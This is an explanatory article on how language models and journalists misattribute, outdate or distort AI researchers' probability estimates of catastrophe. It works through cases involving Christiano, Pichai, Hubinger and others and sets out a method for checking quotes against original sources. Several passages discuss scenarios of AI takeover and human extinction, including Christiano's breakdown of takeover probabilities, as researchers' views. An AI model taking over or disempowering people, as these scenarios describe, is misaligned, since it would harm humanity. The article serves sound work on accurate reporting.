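# How language models misreport alignment researchers' views and probability estimates

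## What is being reported, and the five ways it goes wrong

People often ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, what a particular researcher thinks about the dangers of AI. They want to know how likely the researcher thinks a catastrophe is, when he or she expects very capable AI to arrive, or which research he or she considers worth doing. The answer may be right, but it may also contain a number that the researcher never gave, gave years ago and has since dropped, or gave about something else.

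Many of the people they ask about are alignment researchers. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes alignment research broadly as the study of whether an AI system will keep behaving according to human intentions and values as it becomes more capable. Much of this research is done at the companies that build the systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has an Alignment Science team that studies how future systems could misbehave and tests safeguards against it.

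The best-known kind of view is a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. People define the catastrophe differently. Some mean human extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The term began as shorthand among the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning and AI risk. The programmer Tim Tyler was probably the first to use it, in a May 2009 comment on the community's forum, LessWrong. It reached a wide public only in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI.

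A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach some defined level of capability. Forecasters usually give a median year, by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. The level matters as much as the year, because the same person can expect AI that does most office work a decade before AI that outperforms every human expert.

A research agenda is a programme of alignment research that a person pursues or recommends. Samuel Marks, for example, leads work at Anthropic on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check. An agenda often contains no numbers, so a model can distort it badly without any figure looking wrong.

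### Where researchers state their views

Papers contain fewer of these views than a newcomer might expect. Researchers give probabilities and dates in podcasts, comments on other people's forum posts, press interviews and posts on X. Finding one remark may mean listening to a two-hour conversation, which partly explains why people ask a model instead.

Informal statements are hard to repeat correctly, partly because they are so short. The speaker leaves the event or the deadline to be inferred from context, which is lost when someone copies the sentence. These statements are also full of hedges, such as a range, a condition or a warning that the number is rough. And researchers who change their minds seldom revise the original page; they say so somewhere else, months later. Most speakers never publish a clarification, but in April 2023 Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI,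 wrote a post to clarify a few numbers he had given on a podcast, because he had seen people misinterpret them.

### The argument of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". More senior people had issued similar warnings at least four times since 2023 (Fortune, 2026), but none had spread as widely as his post, which passed 100 million views. Critics suspected the AI companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations. Coxon replied in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity vested.

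Within hours Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the reply. Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

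The exact wording matters here. The number is a lower limit, so ">10%" could mean 11% or 60%. The estimate is Hubinger's own; Anthropic has assigned no official probability to extinction, as Financial Express explained. The event is the death of every human, but the sentence with the number refers to it only as "it", so a reader needs the previous sentence to understand what is meant. The period runs to about September 2036, while Coxon's "end of the decade" is around 2030, and his sentence gives no percentage. Hubinger also added, as NDTV reported, that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

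Reporters then set other people's numbers beside his. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Hinton at 10% to 20% for human extinction, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 25% for things going "really, really badly". In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, from the same week, Axios gave Amodei's figure as a range, 10% to 25%, for "a catastrophic outcome". Its other entries ranged from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the view of Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) featured nine experts. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* featured five, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, who declines to give a percentage. Campaigners and volunteer editors keep longer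 lists online. The numbers are estimates of different things, although putting them in a single column makes them look like competing estimates of the same thing. A person could consistently put extinction within ten years at 5%, extinction at any time at 15% and things going very badly at 25%.

Readers with no background in the field were acting on these figures. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, faced questions in the Commons about AI's dangers after Hubinger's post. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD asking for a treaty on superintelligence. In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders was convening senators for a briefing, according to Axios. The same Axios article explains that people interpret the number differently. Inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for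 enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but a passenger who heard it from Boeing's head of safety would get off the plane.

Some critics would prefer that nobody give such numbers. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that most non-technical people, including journalists, hear "10%" from an alignment lead and assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a track record of predicting one. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. From the opposite side, If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats even 5% as grounds for extreme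 alarm, but it also declines to endorse the numbers people cite.

Quoting an estimate accurately is a separate matter from whether the estimate is good. Misquoting it does harm whether it is a gut feeling or a warning. If it is a gut feeling, leaving out the speaker's caveat that it is one gives it the false authority that Gold objects to. If it is a warning, the listener needs to know what the danger is and how soon it might come.

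### The five errors

Suppose a made-up researcher, Ines Tolland, put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 30% on a podcast in 2023. In June 2026 she wrote in a forum comment, "Maybe 5 to 15% for AI takeover this century, if governments do nothing. Very rough." She has never given a timeline. In October 2026 someone asks a model about her views.

| Error | What goes wrong | Made-up example of a wrong answer |
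|---|---|---|
| Invented view | The model attributes to a person a view or number that the person never stated | "Tolland expects human-level AI by 2031." |
| Wrong-person error | The model attributes a real statement to someone other than the person who made it | "Tolland puts the chance of a takeover at 60%." (The podcast's host said that.) |
| Outdated view | The model gives as current a view that the person has since replaced | "Tolland puts the chance of a takeover this century at 30%." |
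| Lost hedge | The model repeats a real statement without a range, condition or warning that changes its meaning | "Tolland puts the chance of a takeover this century at 10%." |
| Changed event | The model attaches a real number to a different outcome from the one the person meant | "Tolland's very rough guess is a 5 to 15% chance that AI kills everyone this century, if governments do nothing." |

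Human writers make the same mistakes, and there are real cases from September 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 made a wrong-person error in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), which names Coxon as the researcher who put the risk above 10%.

That week, NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* dropped a hedge from Hinton's answer about the greater-than-10% estimate. When Victoria Derbyshire asked him about it on the BBC's *Newsnight*, he replied, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me" and that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *Will AI End Humanity?* reports him as stating that there is a 10 per cent chance. Hinton did say yes when Derbyshire pressed him, so the shorter version isn't absurd. But calling somebody else's figure reasonable is a weaker claim than offering one's own, and the shorter version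 omits his caveat about how unreliable any such figure is.

Hinton's older number shows how easily an estimate can be attached to the wrong event. In late 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, he gave 10% to 20% for human extinction within three decades. In another interview, which Fortune reported, he gave the same 10% to 20% for AI systems taking over, and called it a "wild guess". AI could take over without killing everyone, so a writer who cites the second interview for a 10% to 20% chance of extinction has reported the wrong event. The same mix-up can happen with two numbers in one article. *Will AI End Humanity?* also has a second "10 per cent", from a survey of more than 270 experts by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which is for more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years.

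Dropping a deadline counts as a lost hedge, because the deadline limited the claim. Replacing it with a different one counts as a changed event, because extinction by 2030 and extinction by 2036 are different outcomes. For example, the summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the risk "this decade", but the article below it gives Hubinger's actual period, "within the next decade", which ends about six years later.

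Outdated views are the hardest to detect from the statement alone, since nothing in the wording shows its date. According to 凤凰网, Hinton told *Newsnight* that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even fewer. Each figure was a correct report of his view when he held it.

An invented view is hard to check because there is no original statement to compare it with, and showing that a person never said something takes a wider search than showing that he did. Marks, the oversight researcher, also posted in support of Coxon. He wrote that AI could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years, but he gave no probability. Any percentage that a model attributes to that post is invented, even if it seems plausible next to Hubinger's.

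One answer can contain several of these errors. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, contains three. It attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, shortens ten years to about four, and changes "more than 10%" to "10%". Chen's opening paragraph gets all three details right. A checker who only marks the headline as wrong will miss that correcting the name would leave two errors.

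### Closed-book answers, search-assisted answers and abstention

A closed-book answer is one that a model gives from its training alone, so it can't include anything said after the training cutoff, the date when the training text ends. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 was not trained on Hubinger's post. If a user asks for his p(doom), the model can only use an older statement, make something up, or decline to answer.

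For a search-assisted answer, software retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input before the model writes. This lets the model use material published after its training cutoff, but it can also repeat any mistakes in the retrieved pages. For example, a search for Coxon's estimate could return Chen's headline, which gives a number that Coxon's post does not contain.

Abstention is a reply that the model doesn't know the person's view or that the person hasn't given one. It is the only correct answer to a question about Tolland's timeline. For Hubinger's p(doom), it is a fair answer from a closed-book model with an early cutoff, but a failure if the model has his post in its context.

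## Finding the original statement and who made it

To check a model's claim about someone's views, a checker finds the person's original words, written or spoken. The checker then creates a reference record, a dated entry with the source, the exact words, and the event, period and conditions the person had in mind. Any model's answer can then be graded against that record.

*P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask* (Bardoonii, 2026), a forum post from 18 April 2026, compares what well-known people had said about AI catastrophe on podcasts. It includes the line "Sundar Pichai also estimates ~10%." Pichai is the chief executive of Google, not an alignment researcher, but this claim can illustrate how to search for an original statement because models produce claims of the same form about researchers and the conversation behind this one is online.

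### From the claim to the conversation

The checker first writes down what the claim contains. This one has a person and a number but no event, deadline, date or named interview, so the checker will have to get those four from the original.

The next step is to check whether the article identifies where the original statement was made, as some do. In its September 2026 list of estimates, Axios reported that Amodei had given Axios his 25% figure "last year", so a checker knows which archive to search. The same list gives Hinton's and Musk's figures without a place or date. When an article doesn't identify the source, the usual method is to search for the person's name with "p(doom)" and "interview", and to look for the earliest results.

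For Pichai, that search leads to June 2025, when several outlets covered his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self-modulating safety theory* (2025) gives the publication date as 5 June. El Cronista's *El CEO de Google confesó que la IA destruirá la civilización* reports that Fridman put the probability at about 10% and Pichai gave no figure. Its headline is much less accurate than the article, since it translates as "Google's CEO confessed that AI will destroy civilization."

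Press articles are useful for finding the original conversation, but a checker shouldn't grade against them. Windows Central's *Google CEO claims the probability of AI causing existential doom* quotes Pichai from Axios rather than the interview, and the quotation has an ellipsis mid-sentence. The article also attributes a 99.999999% probability that AI ends humanity to "multiple reports", without naming anyone who gave that estimate. The figure matches a March 2024 post on X by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote "I am at 99.999999%".

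Agreement between articles adds little evidence when their writers copied from one another. The search ends only at the source where the person first wrote or said the words. For a podcast, that is the recording, and a transcript with timestamps is the quickest way to find the right minute.

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* has a chapter on p(doom) that starts at 00:44:34. Fridman explains the term as the probability that AGI and then superintelligence might destroy human civilization. He loosely defines AGI as AI at human expert level in many fields. Fridman says, "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%", and asks Pichai for his. Pichai talks for about a minute and a half without giving a number. He argues that the risk partly corrects itself because, if p(doom) were really high, all of humanity would at some point unite to bring it down, and people can solve a problem when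 they work on it together. This makes him "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", although he calls the underlying risk "pretty high".

So the 10% is the interviewer's figure, and Bardoonii's line attributes it to the wrong person. Nobody has established whether a person misread the passage or a program supplied the wrong name.

A few minutes earlier, Fridman had asked Pichai whether AGI was possible by 2030, and Pichai answered that he expected it slightly later. A model that declined to give his timeline would therefore be wrong, although declining to give his p(doom) is consistent with this interview.

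### Confirming the speaker

Bardoonii's post has another error of this type. It puts Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, both at around 20%. The two went on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025 to present *AI 2027*, their team's month-by-month scenario of AI progress. Patel published a transcript, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, and the passage is in the part about a race with China. Kokotajlo says that his p(doom) is "sort of infamously high, like 70%", and Alexander then says that his own is "the lowest of anyone on the team", and "more like 20%".

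The post therefore credits Kokotajlo with his colleague's estimate, which is fifty percentage points below his own. It also quotes Alexander as saying he is "not entirely convinced we won't get alignment by default", but in Patel's transcript he says he is "not completely convinced that we don't get something like alignment by default". The meaning is close but the wording differs, so the text in quotation marks came from either another transcript or somebody's paraphrase, and may not be his exact words.

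Both passages contain clues to the speaker's identity besides the printed names. The person who says "about 10%" to Pichai immediately asks, "what would your p(doom) be?", so he must be the interviewer. The person who says 20% to Patel calls himself the writer and "celebrity spokesperson" of the project and talks about "Daniel or Eli" as other people, so he can't be Daniel Kokotajlo. A checker should look for clues like these before trusting a speaker label.

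Speaker labels in automatic transcripts can be wrong for several reasons. One program turns the sound into words, and another sorts the sound by voice (diarization) and produces labels such as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". A person or a simple rule then attaches names to the labels. The diarization program may place a change of speaker a few seconds too early or too late, so that, for example, the end of a question is labeled as part of the answer. It may also merge two similar voices or mislabel speech when people talk at once.

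Mistakes in the naming step do more damage, because one wrong match affects the whole recording. A rule that assumes the first voice is the host's would swap the names on the Fridman episode, which opens with a highlight clip of Pichai talking about his childhood. Patel opens his episode by saying "Today I have the great pleasure of chatting with" and naming his guests. If an automatic transcript puts that greeting under Kokotajlo's name, every later label is suspect. Reading the greeting first is a quick test because it must be the host's, while a bare "20%" could come from any of the speakers.

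Human transcribers make mistakes too. The Lex Fridman Podcast warns that its transcript is human-generated and may contain errors. At 01:12:23, the transcriber split the word "It's" between two speakers, so Pichai's turn ends with "I." and Fridman's begins with "T's better than anything they…". This error is harmless, but a similar one in the p(doom) chapter could have moved Fridman's 10% estimate into Pichai's turn.

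Search tools can also attribute statements to the wrong person. *What's actually inside 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts?* describes the tool behind Bardoonii's post, which covers 392 episodes in 75,534 searchable "moments". About 80% of the results have a speaker's name, and the tool's developer explains that it took the name from the episode's title when the episode's data lacked one. Interview titles usually name the guest but not the host, so the tool could easily attribute Fridman's 10% to Pichai. Patel's title names both guests, so Alexander's 20% could be attributed to Kokotajlo.

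The way the tool divides recordings may make this worse. All ten timestamps the developer quotes are multiples of 40 seconds, which suggests that the tool cuts at fixed intervals and not where the speaker changes. In the Pichai interview, the question and the start of the answer are only 29 seconds apart, so a single result could contain both.

This explanation fits both errors, but it is a guess. Someone skimming search results could have made the same two mistakes even if every label had been correct. In a follow-up, *I indexed 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, the developer says they are not an alignment researcher, built the tool with AI help and no software background, and want readers to report wrong results.

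The follow-up also lists gaps in the tool's coverage. The tool had only three appearances by Yudkowsky, no written discussions, and no episodes of Doom Debates, a show whose host asks guests for their p(doom). Finding no estimate with such a tool is therefore weak evidence that a person never gave one. Before recording that someone has given no estimate, a checker should also search that person's own posts and comments, and note the places searched and the date.

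### Copying the words and writing the record

Once the checker is certain who spoke, they copy the whole exchange, including the question, because often only the question defines the event. In Pichai's exchange with Fridman, for example, only Fridman defines doom. The copied passage also has to continue past the number, because the speaker may explain later what he was estimating. Several paragraphs after giving his 20%, Alexander adds that the figure is "literally just p(doom) and not p(doom or oligarchy)", and that many of the futures in which humanity survives are still very bad.

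The copied words then need to be checked against the recording, since a transcript can be wrong. For example, the episode with Pichai's reply opens with a highlight from it, so the transcript has the same sentence twice, with different wording. In the p(doom) chapter, Pichai says, "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In the opening highlight, the transcriber has "but that doesn't mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Read literally, the highlight has Pichai denying that he thinks the risk is high.

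Windows Central quotes Pichai as saying "but ... the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Only the highlight version has "but" at this point, and the ellipsis falls exactly where the words "that doesn't mean I think" would be. Whoever shortened the sentence evidently took Pichai to mean that the risk is high. The rest of his reply supports that reading, since he goes on to express faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment", which would be odd to say about a small danger. Still, only listening can settle which words he used, and the record should mark the wording as unconfirmed until someone has listened.

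The record should include the medium, because it indicates how carefully the speaker chose their words. Fridman introduced p(doom) as "one more kitchen question", and an answer to that should be read more loosely than a sentence in an edited essay. The record should also give the date of the statement, never the date somebody looked the page up. One public list puts Shane Legg's 2011 answers under 2025 because the two dates were confused. For a podcast, the date to use is usually the publication date, with a note that the conversation took place earlier.

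The completed record for Pichai looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet |
| Question | What is his p(doom)? |
| Answer | He gave no number in this interview |
| Source | Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 471, chapter "P(doom)", 00:44:34 to 00:46:39 |
| Medium | Spoken interview, with a human-made transcript |
| Date | Published 5 June 2025; day of recording unknown |
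| How the speaker was confirmed | The man who gives "about 10%" then asks Pichai for his number |
| Exact words | Full exchange on file. Key phrases: "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" and, separately, "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" |
| Event | Fridman's definition: AGI and then superintelligence destroying human civilization |
| Period | None stated |
| Conditions | His optimism depends on humanity uniting against the danger if the risk is high |
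| Still to do | Listen to the sentence that the transcript has in two versions; search for later statements |
| Known wrong version | "Sundar Pichai also estimates ~10%" (wrong-person error, April 2026) |

The "Answer" field covers only this interview because the search for Pichai's other statements is still to be done. If a checker later sees the same 10% in a model's answer, the last field will show where it could have come from. Fridman needs a separate record with the same source and his 10%.

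### What the public lists are good for

Most claims about p(doom) pass through a public list, so a checker needs to know how far to trust each one. The longest is a table in an online encyclopedia that volunteers edit. It has about forty names, most with a date and a link. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. Alexander published a much shorter list in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2023). *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey paper, introduces the subject with the figures of two famous people.

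They disagree about a good many people. The PauseAI column below covers its job titles and notes, as they stood in May 2026.

| Person | Encyclopedia table | PauseAI | Astral Codex Ten | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | AI safety scientist | – | 99% |
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01%; previously at Meta | "less likely than an asteroid"; **old job:** "works at Meta" | – | Effectively zero |
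| Paul Christiano | 50%; formerly at the US AI Safety Institute | **Old job:** at the US AI Safety Institute | 10–20% | – |
| Holden Karnofsky | 10–90% | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 50%, "on a somewhat related question" | – |
| Will MacAskill | 1–10% | – | 3% | – |
| Scott Aaronson | 5–50%, depending on the definition of doom | – | 2% | – |
| Lina Khan | About 15%; former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | **Old job:** "head of FTC" | – | – |

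The differences have several causes, and a checker can find most of them by opening the links. The simplest case is Yampolskiy's. Field cites the X post from March 2024 for Yampolskiy's 99%, but Yampolskiy wrote 99.999999% there. Field's figure puts the chance that things turn out well at one in a hundred, which is a million times higher than the one in a hundred million implied by Yampolskiy's.

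The encyclopedia's editors mistook a criticism of other people's overconfidence for an estimate by Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy. Their table lists his estimate as 10–90%, which they took from his 2022 post about a scenario in which very powerful AI arrives soon. He wrote there that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover in that scenario under 10% or over 90%. Alexander lists 50% for him, but does warn that the question was a different one.

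Christiano's 10–20% and 50% are probabilities of different outcomes, so both may be correct. Bardoonii's post gives 10–20% for the philosopher MacAskill, which brings the number of figures attributed to him to three. The editors cite an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast for their 1–10%, and Bardoonii also drew on that show, so the recording is the place to check what MacAskill said.

An entry that links to the right source can still differ slightly from it. The encyclopedia gives Kokotajlo's estimate as 70–80% and cites his conversation with Patel, but in the passage where he gives his estimate, he says "like 70%". The 80% might come from something he said elsewhere. Until a checker finds such a statement, the record should quote the transcript.

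The encyclopedia table is nevertheless the best starting point because of its links, dates and notes. Checking it would have exposed the Pichai error in a minute, because the editors list Fridman at 10%, link to the exact sentence in the transcript, and have no entry for Pichai. The column of percentages, however, hides how much the editors had to interpret. The notes under the table are often closer than the percentages to what the person said.

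PauseAI also links each percentage to a source and warns readers that the people listed use different definitions of doom and often give no time horizon. Some of the job titles on its list are out of date, and the numbers in those entries may be too. The list mixes individuals with survey averages and with comparisons such as Russian roulette and a gunshot wound to the chest. The comparisons serve the group's campaign well, but a checker copying from the list has to make sure that a row is about a person.

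Alexander's list is good evidence of what one well-informed writer believed about his peers on 13 March 2023. He wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to think >90%", which is a reader's impression, not a quotation. He also said he had trouble thinking of other famous pessimists who had given a specific number, so the list is not a representative sample of the field. His own estimate has since changed, from about 33% in the list to the 20% he gave Patel two years later.

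Field's paper is the least useful of the four for checking a named person's views, despite having "P(doom)" in its title. He emailed 1,090 people, about 10% of whom replied, and reported on 111 anonymous respondents. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These results describe a group, only about 9% of whom were safety researchers, and don't give any individual's p(doom). If a model cites the survey as the source of a particular researcher's estimate, the citation is wrong even if the number is correct.

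## Working out what a stated probability covers

Once a checker has the speaker's exact words, they can work out what the number measures by asking which event the speaker meant, by when, and on what condition. It also matters whether the number reflects only the speaker's own reasoning or also gives weight to other people's opinions, whether it is a point or a range, and how firmly the speaker holds it.

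In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for "the probability of Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". Her short reply, which *If Anyone Builds It* reprints, answers most of these questions.

| Question | Krakovna's answer |
|---|---|
| Which event? | Her own death from AI |
| By when? | Before 2100 |
| On what condition? | None stated |
| Whose judgement? | Her own; she doesn't mention anyone else's |
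| Point or range? | "like 20 percent or something" |
| How firmly held? | "off the top of my head" |

The reply appears in a collection of estimates of human extinction "or similarly disastrous outcomes", but Krakovna was estimating her own chance of dying because of AI. An AI-caused accident could kill her and leave humanity intact, or she could die of old age before a catastrophe in the 2090s. A model that says Krakovna puts extinction at 20% by 2100 gets the name, number and deadline right but reports the wrong event.

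Few speakers answer every question. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50% for AI systems wiping everyone out "given an undefined time period", which at least makes the missing timeframe explicit. When a speaker leaves something out, the checker should record it as "not stated" rather than infer it from what similar people have said.

### How one person can truthfully give two numbers

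Conditions cause a lot of confusion, because a researcher can give two very different numbers without having changed her mind. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires advanced AI, so that the chance of one is zero until advanced AI exists. Then, for any date T:

P(catastrophe by T) = P(advanced AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T | advanced AI by T)

The upright bar means "given that". The probability on the left is unconditional, and the last one is conditional on advanced AI having arrived.

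Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance of advanced AI by 2040 and, if it has arrived by then, a 25% chance that it has caused a catastrophe. Her unconditional estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2040 is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. She will answer 10% if an interviewer asks how likely such a catastrophe is by 2040, and 25% if the interviewer asks how likely it would be if advanced AI had arrived by then. Both answers are accurate, but a list of her estimates by interview year that showed 25% and then 10% would make her seem to have become more optimistic.

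The formula also shows that an unconditional estimate can change for two reasons. If she comes to expect advanced AI sooner and raises the 40% to 80%, her unconditional estimate doubles to 20%, even though she thinks the technology is as dangerous as before.

The starting assumption doesn't fit the views of someone who thinks that weaker AI could help terrorists start a catastrophic pandemic. That person has to add a second term for the futures in which advanced AI hasn't arrived. If the chance of catastrophe in those futures is 2%, the extra term is 0.60 × 0.02, which raises the total from 10% to 11.2%.

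### The podcast behind "50% chance of doom"

Paul Christiano has given more separate probability estimates than almost anyone in the field, and the press has mixed them up. On 24 April 2023 he was the guest on *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, an episode of the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless. The chapter "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" starts at 9:20.

Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in 'doom'* (2023) contains the fullest printed version of Christiano's answer. Asked by the hosts about a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", he gave "something like a 10-20% chance" of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He then explained that Yudkowsky expects an extremely fast transformation once AI exists, while he himself imagines about a year in which AI goes from "a pretty big deal" to accelerating change,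 followed by further acceleration. On that view, he said, many things "may feel like AI problems because they happen very shortly after you build AI". After this explanation, he said that "overall, maybe you're getting more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level.

The second number seems to cover more than the first. It includes disasters that follow soon after AI without any takeover, and the period it covers starts when human-level AI arrives, whenever that is.

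Business Insider put the 50% in its headline on 3 May but quoted both that figure and the 10–20%. On the same day Cuthbertson (2023), in *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, reported the 50% and left out the 10–20%. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, quoted both, but in reverse order and without the remarks about acceleration that connect them, so his readers couldn't tell why the same person had given two estimates. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the 10–20% range in her headline.

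Even David Hoffman, one of the hosts, changed the event that the probability covers. His announcement *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, written before the episode came out, gave only the 10–20% figure and applied it to misalignment that leads to "a catastrophic outcome for the human race". A model that searches for this conversation could therefore return 10–20%, 20% or 50%, and find a headline or article to support each.

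### What Christiano wrote three days later

Christiano published his clarification, a post called "My views on 'doom'", on 27 April 2023, six days before the articles of 3 May, but Business Insider, Cuthbertson and Bove don't mention it.

In the post, he distinguishes dying from having a bad future. He uses "AI takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and that people failed to build ones that share their values or care much about helping them. A takeover need not kill anyone, and he allows that the result might not be terrible, although he expects it to be pretty bad on average. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that can make human labour obsolete.

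His three main figures are 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" in the same ten years. They overlap, so adding them to get 88% would be a mistake. He gave enough detail to separate them into outcomes that don't overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most humans die | 11% |
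| AI takes over and most humans survive | 11% |
| AI doesn't take over, but most humans die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Neither happens, but people ruin the future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

Christiano stated the figures in the first, third and fourth rows, and the other two come from subtraction. The first two rows add up to his 22%, the first and third add up to his 20%, and the first four add up to his 46%.

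The "50/50 chance of doom" from the podcast is close to the table's 46%, about a third of which involves neither a takeover nor mass death. The podcast's 10–20% for a takeover with many or most people dead is close to the 11% in the table's first row. So he seems to have meant much the same thing on both occasions, but the headlines didn't distinguish between the events.

He also split the 22% into 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by smarter systems that those systems build. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that number. He said readers should treat all his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", a joking way of saying that even the first digit is doubtful, and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Rounding 46% to "about half" therefore does no harm,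 but a model that repeats "46%" without the warning makes the estimate seem much more careful than it was.

Some of the definitions are in his replies to comments, so a checker who reads only the post will miss them. He says there that "most humans" means more than half, and that nearly all of the takeover risk falls within ten years of powerful AI, although the list of estimates gives no deadline for that risk. He also admits that in one place he imprecisely treated the death of most humans without a takeover as roughly the same as extinction.

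Another reader asked whether the numbers assumed that nobody would try to prevent a disaster. Christiano answered that they were "all-things-considered estimates", which included people doing their best. The phrase usually means that a person has given weight to other people's opinions, so the record should say which sense applies. If nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he thought the chance of one by human-built systems would be about 50%, compared with his estimate of 15% with those efforts included. If nobody ever made an effort, it might eventually reach 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent idea, and a quotation of the 80–90% should include that doubt.

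A grader could treat short summaries of the post like this. All three are made up.

| Summary | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Paul Christiano's p(doom) is 50%." | Lost hedge | The rounding is fine. But the answer omits the ten-year period after powerful AI and doesn't define doom, so many readers will think of everyone dying. |
| "Christiano sees a 22% chance that AI takes over and kills most people." | Changed event | The 22% includes takeovers that most people survive. For this event he gave 11%. |
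| "In April 2023 Christiano guessed, very roughly, that there was a 20% chance of most people dying within ten years of AI making human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future in that time." | Correct | It has the date, both events, the period and the warning. It leaves out the takeover figure but doesn't distort anything. |

None of these figures has a calendar date, because the ten years start when somebody builds powerful AI. To get a dated figure, a reader would need Christiano's estimate of when that will happen. The episode summary for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* gives 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, but doesn't specify the level of AI. If the level is the same as in the post and the danger doesn't depend on the arrival date, the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2040 and humanity ruins its future within ten years of its arrival is 0.40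 × 0.46, or about 18%. Christiano could truthfully have given either 46% or 18%, depending on the question. But the 18% is a reader's calculation, so a model that attributes it to him is reporting an estimate he didn't give.

### His statement of September 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit on 9 September 2026, the day after Hubinger's post. He also joined its safety and security committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he works with the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. The OpenAI Foundation describes the committee's remit as safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

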